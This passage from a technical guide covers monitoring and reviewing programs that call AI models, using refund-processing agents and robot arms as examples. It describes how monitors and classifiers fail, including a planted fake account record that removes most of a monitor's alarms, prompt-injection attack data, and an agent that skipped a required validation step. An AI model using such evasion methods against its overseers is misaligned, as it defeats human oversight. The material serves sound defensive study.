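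The false alarms come mainly from information missing from the records. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. The rule for payments therefore flags every payment, and a search for risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. STAC has explicit approvals in only six of its 483 attacks, and neither collection records the time of each event. By contrast, in τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the change.

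Where the records identified the recipient of a payment, the authors could write a better rule. It flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in earlier account data. They then tested whether an attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line, formatted like an account record, in text that the agent reads:

| What the monitor uses, in AgentDojo's banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms removed by the planted line |
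|---|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | does not apply |
| Whether the recipient appeared earlier | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Whether a lookup that the agent made returned the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The last two rules gave different results only under attack, so a team that tested only ordinary runs would have had no reason to prefer the safer one. The rates for harmless runs are rough because they come from only 25 runs. The fix wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the service that answers the lookup.

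The authors conclude that a formal monitor is worth having when the trace contains a reliable history. They propose recording twelve fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval number, the source of the data and the state before and after. A hybrid program can supply these with little extra work because its own code looks up the order, requests the approval and makes the payment. The monitor also needs a rule that fits the business. For the shop, "every payment above $200 needs an approval for that order and amount" flags only real violations, while "every payment needs approval" would flag all automatic refunds.

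### Facts the watched model should not supply

A complete trace is still misleading if the monitored model itself fills in the important parts. In Ferrando's example, a LangGraph program responds to computer incidents. A model repeatedly chooses the next action, such as collecting diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, applying a repair or sending a report. A repair requires an approval within the monitor's last six steps and a checkpoint within its last three.

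The model can attach a note to its choice, but the monitor never receives the note. Separate code validates each approval and reports it to the monitor, so if the model writes that a manager has approved the repair, the monitor's record doesn't change and the repair stays blocked. Ferrando ran this version four times with a small model. The runs show that the parts work together, but not how often a model would make such a claim.

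A larger set of scripted tests shows what happens when a supplied fact is wrong. In one case, a report contained a secret but its label described it as safe. The monitor that relied on the label let the report through. Another monitor, which read the report itself and checked its destination, caught it. The scripts made 34 requests, of which six were unsafe:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
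|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Order of steps only | 2 | 0 |
| Report contents only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ferrando designed the cases to need both monitors, so the perfect score doesn't predict performance elsewhere. In another test, an approval for one incident preceded a report about another. The monitor blocked the report when its input included the incident number and allowed it when the number was missing.

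A model can also be wrong about whether it followed a rule, without inventing anything. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that processed video from a car. A rule required it to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it. The agent skipped this and later ran a format check on the final result. They warn that an agent could mistake the later check for the required one, and that an attacker could encourage the mistake. Their monitor therefore reads a separate record of the tool calls. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It can't see steps that a script performs internally, without a tool call.

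For a shop that requires returns, the return status should come from the warehouse's scanner. If a model filled in "return received: yes" from the customer's email, a customer could pass the monitor's check by writing "I sent it back on Monday".

Such a monitor adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. In Ferrando's measurements, one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight added about 0.9. These monitors did no real checking, so the figures cover only the time needed to connect them, but checking simple rules about order adds little to that.

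### How many alarms are real?

All eight of the day's wrongful approvals can obey every rule about order, so finding them means examining the evidence again.

Suppose a second model checks every verdict. Over 25 days the program makes 10,000 verdicts, of which 2% are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 3% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
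| Wrong verdicts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right verdicts | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 454 alarms, or 35%, are real. Right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more alarms than the errors do. If *e* is the error rate, *s* the share of errors that the checker catches and *f* the share of right answers that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

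> *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

This share falls as the program improves. If the shop reduces errors to 0.5% and keeps the same checker, only 12% of the alarms will be real. Employees may then start to ignore the alarms.

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code provides a real pair of rates. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides whether each proposed action may go ahead without asking the user. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's figures, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went too far. With a second stage added, the system wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. If the shop had checkers with these rates, 10,000 verdicts with 2% errors would give:

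| | Alarms | Real alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 1,020 | 187 (18%) | 13 |
| Both stages | 205 | 166 (81%) | 34 |

The second stage would remove nearly 800 false alarms and miss about 21 more errors. That's probably a good trade for refunds of up to $200, but it would be a bad one if each missed error could destroy a customer's data.

The 17% comes from 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The rate also depends on the type of case. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier didn't monitor edits to files. The shop should measure its checker on errors that call 2 has actually made, since two models often misjudge the same photograph.

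### Which cases should people review?

The simplest alternative is to have an employee confirm every refund, but people quickly get worse at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937. The share the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

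A cracked vase is easier to recognise than a dangerous command, so the shop's employees will probably do better. The shop can check this by mixing a few old cases with known answers into the employees' work and counting how many they get right. Short sessions and small batches should also help.

If employees can review only 5% of cases, the shop has to choose between measuring errors and finding them. A random sample measures the error rate, but of 500 cases picked at random from 10,000, only about ten will be wrong. Reviewing the cases where the model seems least sure finds more errors but exaggerates the rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recommends using confidence to choose cases and then correcting for the way they were chosen. For example:

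| | Cases | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1,000 | all | 120 | 120 |
| High confidence | 9,000 | 450 at random | 4 | 80 |

The reviewers found errors in 8.6% of the cases they read, but the estimated error rate for the whole program is 2%, or 200 in 10,000. Four errors are too few for a precise figure, but without the random sample the shop could not estimate how many confident verdicts are wrong.

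*The record is part of the task* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which aviation safety reports to review first. Starting with reports where different records of the same event led to different answers found more errors than starting with the least confident answers, at every review budget from 1% to 30%. The shop could try this by asking the model for one verdict from the email and another from the photograph, then reviewing the cases where they differ.

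A supplier may advertise a checker with a single score for how well it ranks errors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains that the usual score, AUROC, gives a review rate of 80% as much weight as a rate of 5%. The shop should instead check how many errors the checker puts in the 5% of cases that employees will read. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on what a reviewer can still change. A doubtful $190 payment waiting for approval deserves attention before an equally doubtful one that has already gone through.

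### A threshold that adjusts itself

Choosing the confidence threshold by hand is awkward because the model and the customers can both change. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give a method that adjusts it automatically. The shop first picks α, the share of all errors that may escape review. The program then handles each case as follows:

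1. Give the decision a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is below the threshold τ, send the case to a reviewer. Otherwise, send it with a small probability γ, as a spot check.
3. If a spot check finds an error, raise τ by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, where η sets the size of the adjustments.
4. If a reviewer finds an error below the threshold, lower τ by ηα.

With α at 10% and γ at 5%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17η, while an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η. The first adjustment is larger because only one in 20 confident cases is spot-checked, so each error found there represents about 20 such errors.

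The method works even if the score is inaccurate, but people then have to review more cases. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged eight times whether a chatbot's response was safe, and the score was the share of "safe" votes. Across tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labelling, the share of errors that escaped was generally close to the target, though some versions of the method exceeded it slightly.

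They prove that the expected share of escaped errors is within (1/η + 1/γ)/*n* of α, where *n* is the expected number of errors. The guarantee holds for any data, but it is weak when errors are rare. With η at 0.01 and eight errors a day, the margin is 50 percentage points after a month and about four after a year. A variant limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions, so its margin shrinks as the number of decisions grows. At 400 decisions a day, the margin is one percentage point after a month.

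The proof also assumes that reviewers are always right, which is hard to accept after the results from Anthropic's testers. Suppose 10% of errors are never reviewed and employees overlook 20% of the rest, which is another 18% of all errors. The shop would then miss 28% of errors while appearing to meet the method's 10% target.

### Noticing drift

Error rates can change while the program's code stays the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists three causes: the provider changes the model, users start sending different inputs, or prompts grow longer and the answers get worse. In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently. About a week passed before the change became known through their forum posts, and no monitoring system had raised an alarm.

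*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a very cheap test for changes by a provider. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" to a model and asked for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages from two adjacent 24-hour periods and looks for a difference much larger than the usual fluctuation.

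They followed 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers hadn't announced, or nearly one per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found no suspected changes in the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. At the prices they used, the test costs $0.14 a year for each service, compared with $146 or $332 for older methods.

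Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned these probabilities. The test also can't show whether a change matters to the shop, because either a new model or a new graphics processor can trigger it. After an alarm, the shop should therefore run a test on its own cases.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for that test. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* of the program chooses for request *x*, the drift between two versions is

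> *D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

The shop estimates *D* by running both versions on a fixed set of requests and counting how many outcomes change. Since some verdicts vary from run to run, it should first run the same version twice to see how many outcomes change anyway. *D* doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, and it misses changes in wording that leave the outcome the same, so call 3's replies could become rude without affecting it.

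The choice of cases determines how quickly the shop will notice a problem. Suppose a model change raises wrongful approvals from 8 to 16 a day. The program's approval rate rises from 85% to 87%, but the daily rate often varies that much by chance. A week's total would have about an even chance of triggering an alarm set at three standard deviations. A month's total would almost certainly trigger it, but by then the extra refunds could have cost up to $48,000.

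A nightly test on 150 old requests for undamaged items would be much faster. Wrongful approvals in that set would rise from about 20 to about 40 on the first night. But the set stays the same, so the shop still needs its random sample of current cases to detect that customers have started sending edited photographs.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can hold an action until somebody has checked it, or let it happen and leave the check for later:

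| | Block first | Review later |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every flagged customer waits, including honest ones | None |
| Staff | Someone must be available while the program runs | Employees can work through a batch once a day |
| Wrongful payment | The money never leaves | The shop must recover the money or accept the loss |
| Wrongful refusal | The customer hears nothing until staff decide | The customer gets an apology and a late refund |

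Whether an action can be undone matters most in deciding when to review it. Barke and Murali distinguish wrong turns, which a program can still correct, from actions it can't take back, such as sending an email or disclosing private information. The shop can correct a wrongful refusal the next day, so it can review refusals later, as long as it does so before the customer gives up. Money is harder to recover from a dishonest customer, so flagged payments should wait for review. A reply can't be unsent, so the code should check the amounts in it before sending it.

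The cost of blocking depends on how many alarms are false. If an employee earning $30 an hour takes three minutes to check each flagged case, a check costs $1.50. In the example with 454 alarms, staff check about 2.8 cases for each real error, which costs about $4.26. Blocking a $190 refund is worthwhile, but blocking a $3 one costs more than it saves, even before counting the annoyance to honest customers. The shop could let the smallest refunds through and review a sample of them later.

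Retries suit temporary faults, such as a lookup that timed out. A disputed verdict should go to a person, because repeated calls give a wrong answer more chances to pass.

The shop also has to decide what the program should do when the monitor fails. If the monitor doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the program should hold the payment, because a short delay does less harm than an unchecked refund. It can still forward ordinary emails to the support desk, where an employee will read them anyway. The monitor should also record its own failures, because it raises no alarms when it stops working, and the shop could easily conclude that the program has stopped making mistakes.

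## Robot programs that call models to perceive the scene

The refund program can hold a doubtful payment overnight, and the only harm is a delay for the customer. A robot program usually acts on a model's answer within seconds, and a wrong answer can send the arm to the wrong place. Most of the model calls in these programs are questions about the scene, such as where the red block is or which of two plates is larger.

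### A program that finds a block and moves it

For their code-as-policies programs of 2022, Liang and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model that is now long obsolete, and showed it a list of robot functions and a few sample commands with matching code. For a request to move the red block a bit to the right, Codex wrote the equivalent of this:

```
block = get_pos("red block")
target = block + [0.1, 0]
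put_first_on_second("red block", target)
```

The first line uses an object detector to find the block. The second computes a point 10 cm to its right, and the third has the arm pick up the block and put it there. The person didn't give a distance, so the model interpreted "a bit" as 10 cm. In another example, a person asked the robot to repeat a movement faster, and the model raised the speed setting from 0.1 to 0.2.

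The third line may also call a model. The paper's example of such a pick-and-place function is CLIPort, a neural network that finds the named objects itself. A reviewer who listed only the detector would miss this second call, and on a table with two red blocks, the two models could choose different blocks.

The system's safety check rejects any code that imports other software, uses Python's special variables or calls `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. This helps keep the program away from the rest of the computer. The check doesn't examine distances or speeds, so a program that drives the arm into the table would pass. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the system has the model write that function and any missing functions it calls, so a reviewer needs to see the completed program.

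In the loop for the apple command described at the start, nothing stops the robot if the detector misses the apple. A distance limit would fix this, and a reviewer can see without running the code that the limit is missing.

### The model that writes and the models that perceive

A robot program of this kind depends on two sorts of model, which need different oversight:

| | Writing model | Perception models |
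|---|---|---|
| When it works | Before the program runs | During every run, often several times |
| What it produces | Code | An outline, a point, a position or an answer |
| Typical error | The program tries to place a cube it never picked up | The model points at the wrong can |
| Main oversight | Read the code, test it and freeze it | Test on real camera images, and check the answers during each run |

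The error in the first column occurred in *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where a small model wrote a program to stack a red cube on a green one. The program found both cubes, moved the empty gripper above the green one and opened it. Anyone who read those few lines would notice that the gripper never closed on the red cube, but they could not tell from the code that a perception model confuses two cans.

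Freezing the program makes code review much easier because one review covers every later run, whereas the 2022 system would have needed a new review for each command. Some newer systems let the model that writes the code look at the result and write more code during a task. In *CaP-X*, this helped models recover from failed grasps, but in one form it raised the average time for a cube-stacking trial from 20 seconds to 114. Writing code during a task also means the robot runs code nobody has reviewed, so the limits on what that code can do become the main protection.

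### Separating planning errors from perception errors

When a robot picks up the wrong object, the program may have chosen badly or a perception model may have given it the wrong position. *CaP-X* separates these causes by giving the writing models four versions of the same tasks:

| Tier | Where object positions come from | Functions the program can call |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The simulator's exact records | High-level, such as one that returns a grasp for a named object |
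| S2 | Perception models that process simulated camera images | The same as S1 |
| S3 | As in S2 | Low-level, such as one that computes joint angles, with examples of use |
| S4 | As in S2 | The same as S3, without the examples |

A failure in S1 can't be a perception error, because the program receives the true positions. The drop in success from S1 to S2 shows how much imperfect perception reduces success, and the drop from S2 to S3 shows how much harder it is to write the low-level code. Fu and colleagues ran 12 models on seven tasks, with 100 trials per task in each tier, and average success fell at every step from S1 to S4.

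Even S1 doesn't isolate planning completely, since a well-planned grasp can still slip. The models also wrote a new program for each trial, so comparing S1 with S2 means comparing two collections of programs. A team with a frozen program can make a cleaner comparison by running it from the same starting scenes with exact positions and with real perception. If it succeeded in 90 of 100 scenes with exact positions and 70 with real perception, about 20 of the 30 failures with real perception would come from perception or from how the code handles uncertain positions.

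The software that Fu, Yu and colleagues published with *CaP-X* makes it easy to run a program with exact positions. An ordinary run starts one service that outlines objects, one that proposes grasps and one that computes joint angles. A run with exact positions needs only the last. A settings file selects the services, so a reviewer who receives a test result should check which kind of run produced it.

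Seven of the authors also wrote programs, using the same functions the models had. They spent up to three weeks on each of the hardest tasks, and their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. According to *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, the project's web page, the best models averaged a little over 30% on their first attempt, 56 points below the people. Those models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. The human result will stay useful longer, because it shows that programs debugged by experienced engineers still failed about one time in nine.

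Another experiment kept perception the same and changed only the quality of the code. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding programs that worked with exact positions. They avoided real perception during training because a correct program can fail when it receives a wrong position, and the training would then discourage good code. They tested the model with real perception, first in simulation and then on a real arm:

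| Who wrote the program | Lift a cube, simulated | Stack cubes, simulated | Lift a cube, real | Stack cubes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 25% | 4% | 24% | 12% |
| Model after training | 80% | 44% | 84% | 76% |
| People | 93% | 73% | 92% | 84% |

The improvement after training must come from better code, since the perception models stayed the same. The human programs still failed in 27 of 100 simulated stacking trials, and the table doesn't show how many of those failures began with a wrong position. The trained model did much better at stacking on the real arm than in simulation. Each real-arm figure comes from only 25 trials, but a 32-point difference is hard to attribute to chance. A team shouldn't count on simulation being the harder test, as it was here.

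In a separate set of simulated tasks, Fu and colleagues prompted SAM 3, a model that outlines named objects, to find the can of alphabet soup, but it often outlined a can of tomato sauce instead. Their agent completed the soup task in only 2% of trials when the objects had changed places and 4% when the instruction had changed. Poor grasps and collisions also caused failures in these scenes, so the mix-up doesn't fully explain the low success rates.

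### BEHAVIOR-Spatial: 469 tests of frozen programs

*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) contains the most detailed test of frozen programs. In its 14 handling tasks, a simulated robot must choose between similar objects or places. For example, it may have to reach the dice closest to a board game, touch the second largest toy or put a bowl on the third shelf of a cabinet.

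For each task, a writing model developed one program as follows:

1. The model read the list of robot functions, looked at pictures of a sample scene and wrote a program.
2. The program ran in a training episode. The model then received the program's printed output, a log of its calls, the final camera pictures and the simulator's verdict, including whether the hand ended nearer the right object or a wrong one.
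3. The model revised the program and repeated this for ten episodes in all.
4. The final version ran once on a separate episode. If it succeeded, the researchers froze it. Otherwise, they froze the latest version that had succeeded during development, or the final version if none had.

The frozen programs then ran on 469 new episodes. The test instructions reversed the relation used in training, so a program developed on "closest" might be tested on "farthest". The programs never received the true positions of objects, but they could call Molmo2-8B, which marks every object in a picture that fits a description, and GPT-5, which answers questions about pictures. A program could call either model any number of times and choose its next action based on the answer, so it could react to the scene even though its code no longer changed.

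A single successful run is weak evidence for freezing a program. A program that fails 80% of the time still has a one-in-five chance of passing, and the last rule in step 4 can freeze a program that has never worked. These rules are reasonable in a benchmark, where every model needs an entry, but an approver should ask for many more runs.

With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the writing model, the programs completed 51.4% of the test episodes (about 241). In 23.5% (about 110), the robot committed to a wrong target by touching the wrong object or putting something in the wrong place. In about 69 others, it made progress towards the right target without finishing. In the remaining 49, it neither made progress towards the right target nor committed to a wrong one.

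| Writing model | Completed | Wrong target | Wrong targets as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 23.5% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.3% | 23.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 8.7% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 7.2% | 59% |

The two small Qwen models have the lowest wrong-target rates only because their programs rarely finished anything. When their programs did select a target, it was usually wrong. An approver who looked only at the wrong-target rate would choose the worst programs in the table.

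The 51.4% average would also be of very little use to a company that wanted a robot for one of these jobs, because success rates varied widely between tasks. Fable 5.1's programs completed 94% of the dice episodes but 22% of those with pizza plates and 18% of those that involved putting a plastic container in a fridge. Its program for placing a carving knife always moved the knife to or toward the correct side, but finished the task only 58% of the time.

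### What caused the wrong targets?

Chen and colleagues don't divide the wrong targets between code and perception. All five writing models had the same perception models, so the gap between 5% and 51% must come from the code. That doesn't settle what caused the errors that remained in the best programs. At least three kinds of fault could produce them:

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
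| Code | The robot drives forward 30 cm, but the program reaches for a position it measured before the move | Read the code |
| Perception | Molmo2-8B fails to mark the largest plate, so the program chooses the second largest | Compare the answer with the true position |
| Movement | The program picks the right plate, but the arm brushes another on the way | Replay the path |

The first example is an easy mistake to make because this robot measures every position from its own base, so the measurements become wrong once the base moves. The third is possible because the basic arm command moves the hand in a straight line, and the scoring counts any touch on another candidate as a wrong target.

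There is good reason to suspect perception errors in many of the 110 cases. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave Molmo2-8B a picture and an instruction and asked it to point to the target, and it pointed to the right region 44.6% of the time. GPT-5 correctly answered 64.7% of four-option spatial questions about single pictures. These figures aren't the programs' error rates, because a program can do better by asking the model for every plate and measuring the plates itself.

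Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct test with another kind of robot controller, a neural network that turns pictures and instructions straight into movements. It completed 27.9% of the same episodes unaided and 44.8% when they marked the true target with a red dot in its camera picture. When Molmo2-8B placed the dots, the controller completed 33.5%, a gain about a third as large. Better perception would therefore help this controller a great deal, but more than half of the episodes would still fail.

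The same experiment would work for the frozen programs. The researchers could rerun the 110 episodes with the simulator's true positions in place of the perception models' answers, as in tier S1, and count how many wrong targets disappeared. They could also replace GPT-5 with a newer model without changing the programs' code. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% on the spatial questions, 17 points higher than GPT-5, so the programs might improve.

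### The simulator waits for the models

In these tests, time stops in the simulator while a program computes or waits for a perception model. Only movements, gripper commands and deliberate waits advance simulated time. A program could spend ten minutes on one question, and every object would still be where it was in the camera image. The researchers stopped a program only after 15 real minutes without a robot command.

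On a real robot, the scene can change during the call. Timings in *CaP-X* give a rough idea of the delay. Excluding code generation, cube-stacking trials took 6.1 seconds with exact positions and 10.4 seconds with perception models. If perception accounts for the difference, it added about four seconds, during which a person can walk five metres. A success rate measured with the scene paused during calls therefore doesn't cover one of the main physical dangers. Chen and colleagues warn against treating simulation results as evidence of safe use.

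### ACE-CaP-0: 240 trials on a real robot

A month later, *ACE-CaP-0* (Wei, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on real hardware. The robot has two arms and three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each of eight tasks, including inserting a charger into a socket, removing a bottle cap and packing shoes into a box. The model could request a demonstration, in which a person guided the arms through the task, build a simulation to compare ideas, or try the program on the robot. People could reset the scene for these trials at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations.

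The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times without help from a person or the model that wrote it. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%. Charger insertion succeeded in all 30 trials, and packing bread, the worst task, succeeded in 25. Average run times ranged from one minute to just over two. The researchers had also used the charger task to choose their development method. Excluding that task, the programs succeeded in 191 of 210 trials, or 91.0%.

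This is consistent with the 51.4% from BEHAVIOR-Spatial because the tasks differ. A program that inserts a charger has to find only one plug and one socket, while most BEHAVIOR-Spatial tasks involve several similar objects and instructions the program hasn't seen. The ACE-CaP-0 programs also had demonstrations and practice on the same robot that ran the final trials. Together, the results suggest that frozen programs can be reliable at a narrow task in a familiar place but are still weak at choosing between similar objects.

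The paper leaves out two things that matter to someone approving a robot. It doesn't describe what happened in the 19 failures, so a harmless miss counts the same as a crushed loaf. It also doesn't name the perception models that the programs call, or state whether they run on the robot's own computer or over a network. Without those details about the models, nobody can tell how the programs would behave during an internet outage or whether a model update would affect them. The inventory of call sites for any robot program should record which model each call uses and where it runs.

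### The charger program that never worked

Before the main trials, Wei and colleagues developed the charger program in six different ways and gave each version 30 real trials:

| Help during development | Where the program was refined | Success | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | Real robot | 60% | 5.9 hours |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | Real robot | 73.3% | 3.8 hours |
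| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | Real robot | 86.7% | 3.7 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations at the start | Real robot | 53.3% | 7.2 hours |
| Robot demonstrations at the start | Simulation only | 0% | 3.5 hours |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | Real robot, with simulation when useful | 100% | 2.6 hours |

The version refined only in simulation went through ten rounds in four parallel copies of the scene. On the real robot, it failed to grasp the plug, so it never reached the socket. The simulated pictures were cleaner than the real ones. The real depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its picture, also has blind regions at close range that the simulation lacked. The program had come to rely on measurements that the real sensor couldn't always supply.

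Wei and colleagues say this explanation is consistent with the failure, but they didn't test it by adding the blind regions to the simulation. They also developed each version only once, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences in the table. The last row does show that simulation itself wasn't the problem. That version also used simulation, and it worked every time because the writing model kept checking its ideas on the robot.

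### Physical limits that the program can't change

Suppose the shop buys a robot arm to pack its vases. A written program finds the ordered vase on a tray, picks it up and puts it in a box. Like the daily cap on refunds, the first protection should hold even if every model answer is wrong. The shop can set three limits:

- The area limit keeps the arm above the tray and the box.
- The speed limit applies to every movement, however the program words the command.
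- The force limit stops the arm when it pushes against something too hard.

An engineer who knows the installation should choose the numbers, because they depend on the arm, the goods and the people nearby. The choice shouldn't be left to the model that writes the program, which may interpret "faster" in its own way.

The limits belong inside the functions that move the robot, or in the controller beneath them, where a generated program can't leave them out. A reviewer should check every function that can cause movement. In the low-level tiers of *CaP-X*, programs can set the arm's joint angles directly, so an area limit inside a function that moves the hand to a position wouldn't apply to those commands. A limit on the hand's position doesn't keep the elbow inside the area either. On one of the project's real robots, setting a maximum force is optional when calling the movement function,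 and the shop should make it compulsory.

The code also has to respond sensibly when the robot reaches a limit. In BEHAVIOR-Spatial, when a movement meets excessive force, the arm backs off and the function returns "pushing" as the reason. A program that just retries the movement would push against the same obstacle again. For the packing robot, one such result could be enough reason to stop and call an employee.

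These limits don't prevent every kind of damage. The arm can pack the wrong vase without leaving its area, and a grip that is safe for a thick vase can break a thin one. The shop could store a maximum grip force for each product in its database, but then the robot has to identify the product it is holding.

### Checking a position before the arm moves

Code can check whether a perceived position is plausible. In one *CaP-X* trial, the program requested a grasp on a red cube and received a point close to the robot's base, about 65 cm from where another function had located the cube. The robot used that point, and the attempt failed. The model writing the program then added a rule that rejected any grasp within 20 cm of the base. This rule would catch the same error again, but not a grasp 30 cm to the left of the cube. A better rule would compare the two positions and reject any grasp more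 than a few centimetres from the object.

For the packing robot, the check could look like this:

```
pictures = take pictures with the top and side cameras
a = locate("blue vase", pictures.top)
b = locate("blue vase", pictures.side)
if a or b is missing: stop and call staff
if a and b are more than 2 cm apart: stop and call staff
if a is outside the tray: stop and call staff
if the pictures are more than 3 seconds old: stop and call staff
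pick up the vase at a
```

Here `locate` calls a pointing model to pick a spot in the picture, then uses the depth camera to turn that spot into a position. If the depth camera returns nothing, as in a blind region, `locate` returns nothing and the program stops rather than using a guessed position. Both positions have to use the same coordinates, so the cameras need calibration. If one of them is knocked, the positions will frequently disagree.

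Each check catches some errors and misses others:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | A point on the wall behind the vase, or a reading that is missing | A wrong vase, which has a perfectly good depth |
| Second view | A stray point, or a camera that has moved | The same mistake in both pictures |
| Tray boundary | A position outside the working area | Any error inside it |
| Size from the catalogue | A vase of the wrong height | Two vases of the same size |
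| Weight after lifting | A wrong item of a different weight | Damage from picking it up |

The second view is least likely to catch mistakes like the one with the soup can. If a model confuses two products from above, it may well confuse them from the side too, since models repeat their own errors. A barcode on the stand beneath each vase would be much better evidence of which vase it is, because reading it doesn't depend on the pointing model.

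The reviewer should also check what the code does when a perception call finds nothing. One program in *CaP-X* lifted a red cube and then looked for it to confirm that the lift had worked. If the model couldn't find the cube, the code treated the lift as a failure, opened the gripper and tried again. But the arm might have hidden the cube from the camera, in which case the robot would drop it. Dropping a cube does little harm, but the same code could break a vase. The program should check the gripper's own sensor for a held object before opening the gripper.

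Another program in that project searched for a brown spill and, if that failed, for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". Such fallbacks help a robot find something to act on, but a vaguer description is more likely to match the wrong thing. The packing program, for example, shouldn't search for just "vase" if it can't find the blue vase.

A prompt can prevent a model from reporting that it found nothing. The prompt for the separate pointing test in BEHAVIOR-Spatial instructed models to always give a point and to choose the most likely object if several seemed plausible. This makes scoring simple, but in the packing program the same instruction would send the arm to some other vase whenever the ordered one was missing.

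### When an answer comes too late

A correct position is useful only while the object is still there. If the grasp tolerates an error of *d* and the object could be moving at speed *v*, the picture can be at most *d*/*v* old when the arm arrives. For vases on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm a second, a tolerance of 2 cm allows only 0.2 seconds. A perception model that takes several seconds can't meet that limit, so the shop would have to stop the belt or track the vase with a faster sensor. On a still tray that nobody touches, three seconds may be fine.

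The program should measure an answer's age from when the camera took the picture. If it counts from when the answer arrives, an answer that spent 20 seconds in a queue looks new. The program should also discard a late answer if it has already taken another picture, because the robot might otherwise base a new movement on the old position.

The age check in the code above runs only after both calls have returned, so a call that never returns would leave the program waiting forever. Each call therefore needs a time limit, and a separate timer should stop the robot if the program itself hangs. How the robot should stop depends on what it is doing. An arm holding a vase should stay where it is with the gripper closed, since cutting power to the gripper could make it drop the vase.

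None of this protects a person who reaches into the tray while the arm is moving. In BEHAVIOR-Spatial, a movement command must finish before the program's next line runs, so the program can't call a perception model to check the scene during the movement. Many robot programs work the same way. The shop needs a sensor, such as a light barrier around the tray, that stops the arm without relying on the program or any model.

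### Trials on the real cameras and the real arm

The experiments above suggest an order for testing, in which each stage adds one source of error:

| Stage | What a new failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Simulation with exact positions | A fault in the code or the planned movement |
| The same simulated scenes with perception models | A perception error, or code that handles uncertainty badly |
| Stored pictures from the real cameras, with the arm switched off | A perception error caused by the real light, lenses or depth sensor |
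| The real arm at low speed with unbreakable objects | A problem with grasping, calibration or timing |
| The real arm at normal speed with ordinary goods | A problem that appears only in normal use |

The third stage takes little effort and is easy to overlook. An employee can photograph several hundred trays, mark the right vase in each and run only the perception calls. The set should include glossy and transparent vases, objects close to the camera, evening light, two similar vases side by side and trays without the ordered vase. If Wei and colleagues' explanation of the charger failure is right, a few real depth pictures of the plug would have revealed the blind regions before the arm moved.

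In the last two stages, the shop should count wrong vases, breakages, excessive force and runs that stopped safely as separate results, because stopping for help in 10% of runs may be acceptable but packing the wrong vase that often isn't. The failure rate could still be nearly 10% after thirty successful runs, by the rule used for testing call 2, so even a perfect score like the charger program's is only early evidence of reliability.

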